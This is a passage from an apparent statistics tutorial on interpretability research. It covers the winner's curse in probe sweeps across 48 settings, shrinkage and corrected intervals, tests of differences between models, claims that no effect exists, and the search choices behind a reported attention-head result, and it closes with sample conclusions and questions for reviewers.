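Suppose all 48 settings had the same true accuracy of 0.54, and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.035. The largest of 48 such errors averages about 2.2 standard deviations, so the expected best score is

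$$0.54 + 2.2 \times 0.035 \approx 0.62.$$

Her best score of 0.60 is slightly below the expected best score, so it is no evidence that layer 9 is special, even if the model does carry the concept at every layer. Correlation between the errors lowers the expected best score, but only to about 0.595 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

This upward bias is the winner's curse. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note that it is greatest when the winner has many close competitors. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) add that it grows with sampling noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. The bias is therefore close to its worst in a small probe sweep with a weak effect.

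The size of the bias depends on what the researcher says the 0.60 measures. Suppose her chosen setting has a true accuracy of 0.54, and the best setting has a true accuracy of 0.57. Then 0.60 overestimates the accuracy of her chosen setting by 0.06, but overestimates the best available accuracy by only 0.03. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish these two errors and show that their difference always equals the regret, which is the accuracy she loses by choosing a setting other than the best.

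Fresh sentences are again the simplest remedy. If she can't get any, she can use cross-fitting, picking a setting on half of the held-out sentences, scoring it on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was best at removing bias from the chosen option's score when the options were similar, but the uncorrected score did best when they were very different. The two halves may also pick different settings, in which case the average reflects how she chooses more than it reflects layer 9.

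Shrinkage pulls an extreme score towards the average of the sweep. A simple version is

$$\hat\theta = \bar x + \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)(x - \bar x),$$

where $x$ is the winning score, $\bar x$ the average score, $s$ the standard deviation of the 48 scores, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the part of each error that the settings don't share. From her table of scores, $\bar x$ is 0.54 and $s$ is 0.024. The answer then depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which she can estimate from the shuffled sweeps.

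| Correlation between errors | σ | Share of the gap above 0.54 that remains | Estimate for layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 56% | 0.57 |

With low or moderate correlation, noise alone would spread the scores at least as widely as observed, so the formula shrinks layer 9's lead to zero. But the formula assumes that layer 9 is an ordinary member of the sweep. If the middle layers really are better than the early ones, shrinking towards the overall average overcorrects. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to this kind of assumption, and their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce the problem.

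She also needs an interval that accounts for her search across the 48 settings. The ordinary 95% interval around 0.60 runs from 0.53 to 0.67. With Bonferroni's correction for all 48 settings, it runs from 0.49 to 0.71. Zrnic and Fithian's method narrows such an interval by ignoring candidates whose scores are too low to have had a real chance of being selected. It would not help much here, because all 48 scores are close enough that none can be ignored. Using the correlation between the scores would narrow the interval somewhat.

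These intervals are valid on average over all the winners a study might have produced. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) aims for the stronger guarantee that intervals are valid for the particular winner the study selected. But Zrnic and Fithian point out that earlier conditional intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close.

If she can do none of this, she can at least publish the whole table so readers can see that 0.60 is at the top of a range centred on 0.54.

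### "Model A shows it more than model B"

Suppose that, with a setting fixed in advance, model A's probe scores 0.60 on the 200 sentences and model B's scores 0.55. When each is tested against guessing, the p-value is 0.003 for A and 0.09 for B. Concluding that A represents the concept and B does not would require a test that compares the two models with each other. If the probes disagree on 80 sentences, with A right on 45 and B right on 35, the p-value for the difference is about 0.31.

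This mistake is very common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. Only 48 reported a valid comparison that supported the title. In 111, the authors tested each sex separately and treated the different p-values as a difference between the sexes. In another 18, the authors ran the right test, found no significant difference and made the claim anyway. An earlier analysis of neuroscience papers, cited in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found the error in about half of those with a suitable design.

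The null distribution that Gröger and colleagues used for the convergence hypothesis has the same limit. Rejecting it means that two models are more similar than expected by chance, not that one pair is more similar than another. Calibrated scores make comparisons between pairs fairer, but the difference between two calibrated scores still needs its own test or interval.

To compare two probes with fixed settings, the researcher can randomly swap the two models' results on each sentence and recompute the difference in accuracy. This treats the two models as exchangeable. She should again keep each template's results together, swapping all of them or none.

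A search makes this harder. If both models have the same 48 settings, she can swap all 48 results together on each sentence and then take each model's best score. But this tests the hypothesis that the two models behave alike at every setting, which she might reject only because they carry the concept at different layers. If one model has more layers, the settings don't match up. Berman and colleagues note that standard resampling methods can fail when the leading options are nearly tied, so the ordinary bootstrap is not a safe substitute. It is simpler to choose each model's setting on one set of sentences and compare the two chosen probes on another.

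However many sentences she tests, her results apply only to these two models. To claim that larger models represent the concept better, she needs several models of each size, with the model as the unit of analysis.

### "There is no effect"

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that there is no effect, as *Interaction effect* explains for experiments where researchers assume a control group shows no change. The researcher's interval for layer 9 extends up to 0.71, so her sweep is compatible with a fairly strong signal.

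To argue for absence, she has to say how small an effect would count as none. If she treats an accuracy below 0.55 as negligible, and the upper 95% limit for every setting is below 0.55, she can claim that no setting does better than that. She doesn't need to correct for the 48 settings, because all of them have to pass, and any setting with a true accuracy above 0.55 would fail at least 95% of the time. The winner's curse now makes her claim harder to support, since the luckiest score has the upper limit most likely to exceed 0.55. If every probe's true accuracy were at chance and the settings were independent, she would need about 1,500 sentences for a roughly 50% probability of success.

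The claim would still cover only these probes, layers and token positions. A different kind of probe might read what hers missed.

### A null covers only the choices it repeats

*Borrowed Geometry* reports four attention heads that stood out both for copying text and in an ablation experiment. It gives four versions of its permutation test, which show how much the result depends on what the shuffles include.

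| What the search covers | p |
|---|---|
| One text score, one cut-off | 0.0013 |
| Three text scores, one cut-off | 0.0013 |
| One text score, three cut-offs | 0.0037 |
| Three text scores and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

The second row is puzzling because a free choice among three scores should raise the p-value, as it does between the last two rows. The test may have combined the three scores into one at that step.

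All four versions hold the heads from the ablation experiment fixed. That experiment removed each of 192 heads one at a time and measured the damage on four tasks that don't involve language. Five heads ranked first or second on at least one task. One of them ranked only 114th for copying text, so it did not meet the paper's definition, which required a high rank on both measures. The shuffles then took the other four as given, although those heads had qualified partly by passing the test that the shuffles were meant to check.

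The paper discloses the fifth head and calculates a p-value of 0.006 for four hits out of five, but this doesn't account for the search over scores and cut-offs. We estimate that the probability of at least four of five random heads qualifying at the widest cut-off, 50 heads, is about 0.017. With three unrelated scores to choose from, it rises to about 0.05. The text experiment measured eight scores, and if all eight were unrelated candidates, the probability would be about 0.13.

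According to the paper, the main cut-off was fixed in advance. If the copying score had been fixed too, 0.006 would be the fairest figure. The shuffles also left out other choices, including the ablation threshold, the length of the test sequences (30 for three tasks and 20 for the fourth) and the block of layers. The appendix lists experiments on three other blocks.

"Borrowed Geometry" limits its claims more carefully. It claims that the two measures overlap statistically and that one of the four heads matters in a robot-control task. Removing that head cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while removing a comparison head cut it to 47%. The paper does not claim that the head performs the same computation on text and in robot control. The comparison head was fairly easy to beat, since it ranked 23rd of the 32 heads in its layer for damage when removed. Three heads did more damage than the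 named one. Across five retrained agents, removing the named head always did more damage than removing the comparison head, but by a smaller factor on average.

### Three ways to write the conclusion

With p = 0.062, the researcher could overclaim:

> Layer 9 encodes whether a sentence describes a past event, with an accuracy of 0.60 (p = 0.004).

The p-value ignores the search, the accuracy is probably too high, nothing singles out layer 9, and "encodes" suggests more than a probe can establish. Her results support something like this:

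> We tried 48 combinations of layer and preprocessing. The best probe, at layer 9 with standardised activations, had an accuracy of 0.60 on 200 held-out sentences. When we repeated the whole search on shuffled labels, the best probe scored at least 0.60 about 6% of the time (p = 0.062). This is weak evidence that a probe can decode the concept from at least one layer. We can't tell from this result which layer, and the probe's true accuracy is probably below 0.60. We will test this setting once on new sentences.

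She could also be too timid:

> The result was not significant, so this study provides no information about whether the model represents past events.

A p-value of 0.062 is almost as strong evidence as one of 0.049, and the sweep gives her a specific setting to test next. But if the 200 sentences come from only six templates, neither the 0.062 nor the supported conclusion is valid.

### Questions for a paper that reports one setting

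Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, offer reviewers general advice on spotting errors. For a paper that reports a single probe, circuit or layer, a reviewer could ask the authors:

- How many settings did you run, including those that failed or that you abandoned?
- Which choices did you take from earlier work on the same data?
- What rule picked the reported setting, and which data did it use?
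- Did you repeat that rule on every shuffle, and which choices did you hold fixed?
- What did you shuffle, and could those units be related to one another?
- How well does a random network do after the same search?
- If you name a layer, how does it compare with its neighbours?
- If you say that two models differ, where is the test of the difference?
- Did you measure the size of the effect on data that played no part in the choice?

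When the authors can't supply the sweep, the reviewer can still work out how much searching would explain the result. As with the best of 48, a p-value of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^K$ if it is the smallest from $K$ independent tries.

| Reported p-value | Independent tries that raise it above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.004 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 52 |
| 0.000001 | about 51,000 |

A p-value of 0.01 should not persuade anyone if the model has 30 layers and the paper doesn't explain why it reports only one. A p-value of one in a million would still be convincing after almost any search by hand, although an automated search could produce one that small by chance. The table doesn't account for wrongly shuffled units or an inflated effect size, and it can be too strict when a p-value is already the smallest that the number of shuffles allows.

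If a paper doesn't report a sweep, the reviewer can't assume that the authors ran only one setting, so she should treat the finding as a hypothesis. The omission is not evidence that the effect is absent or that the authors hid anything. If the activations and labels are public, she can run a plausible sweep herself. Otherwise, the most useful request is for the authors to freeze the reported setting and test it once on new data.
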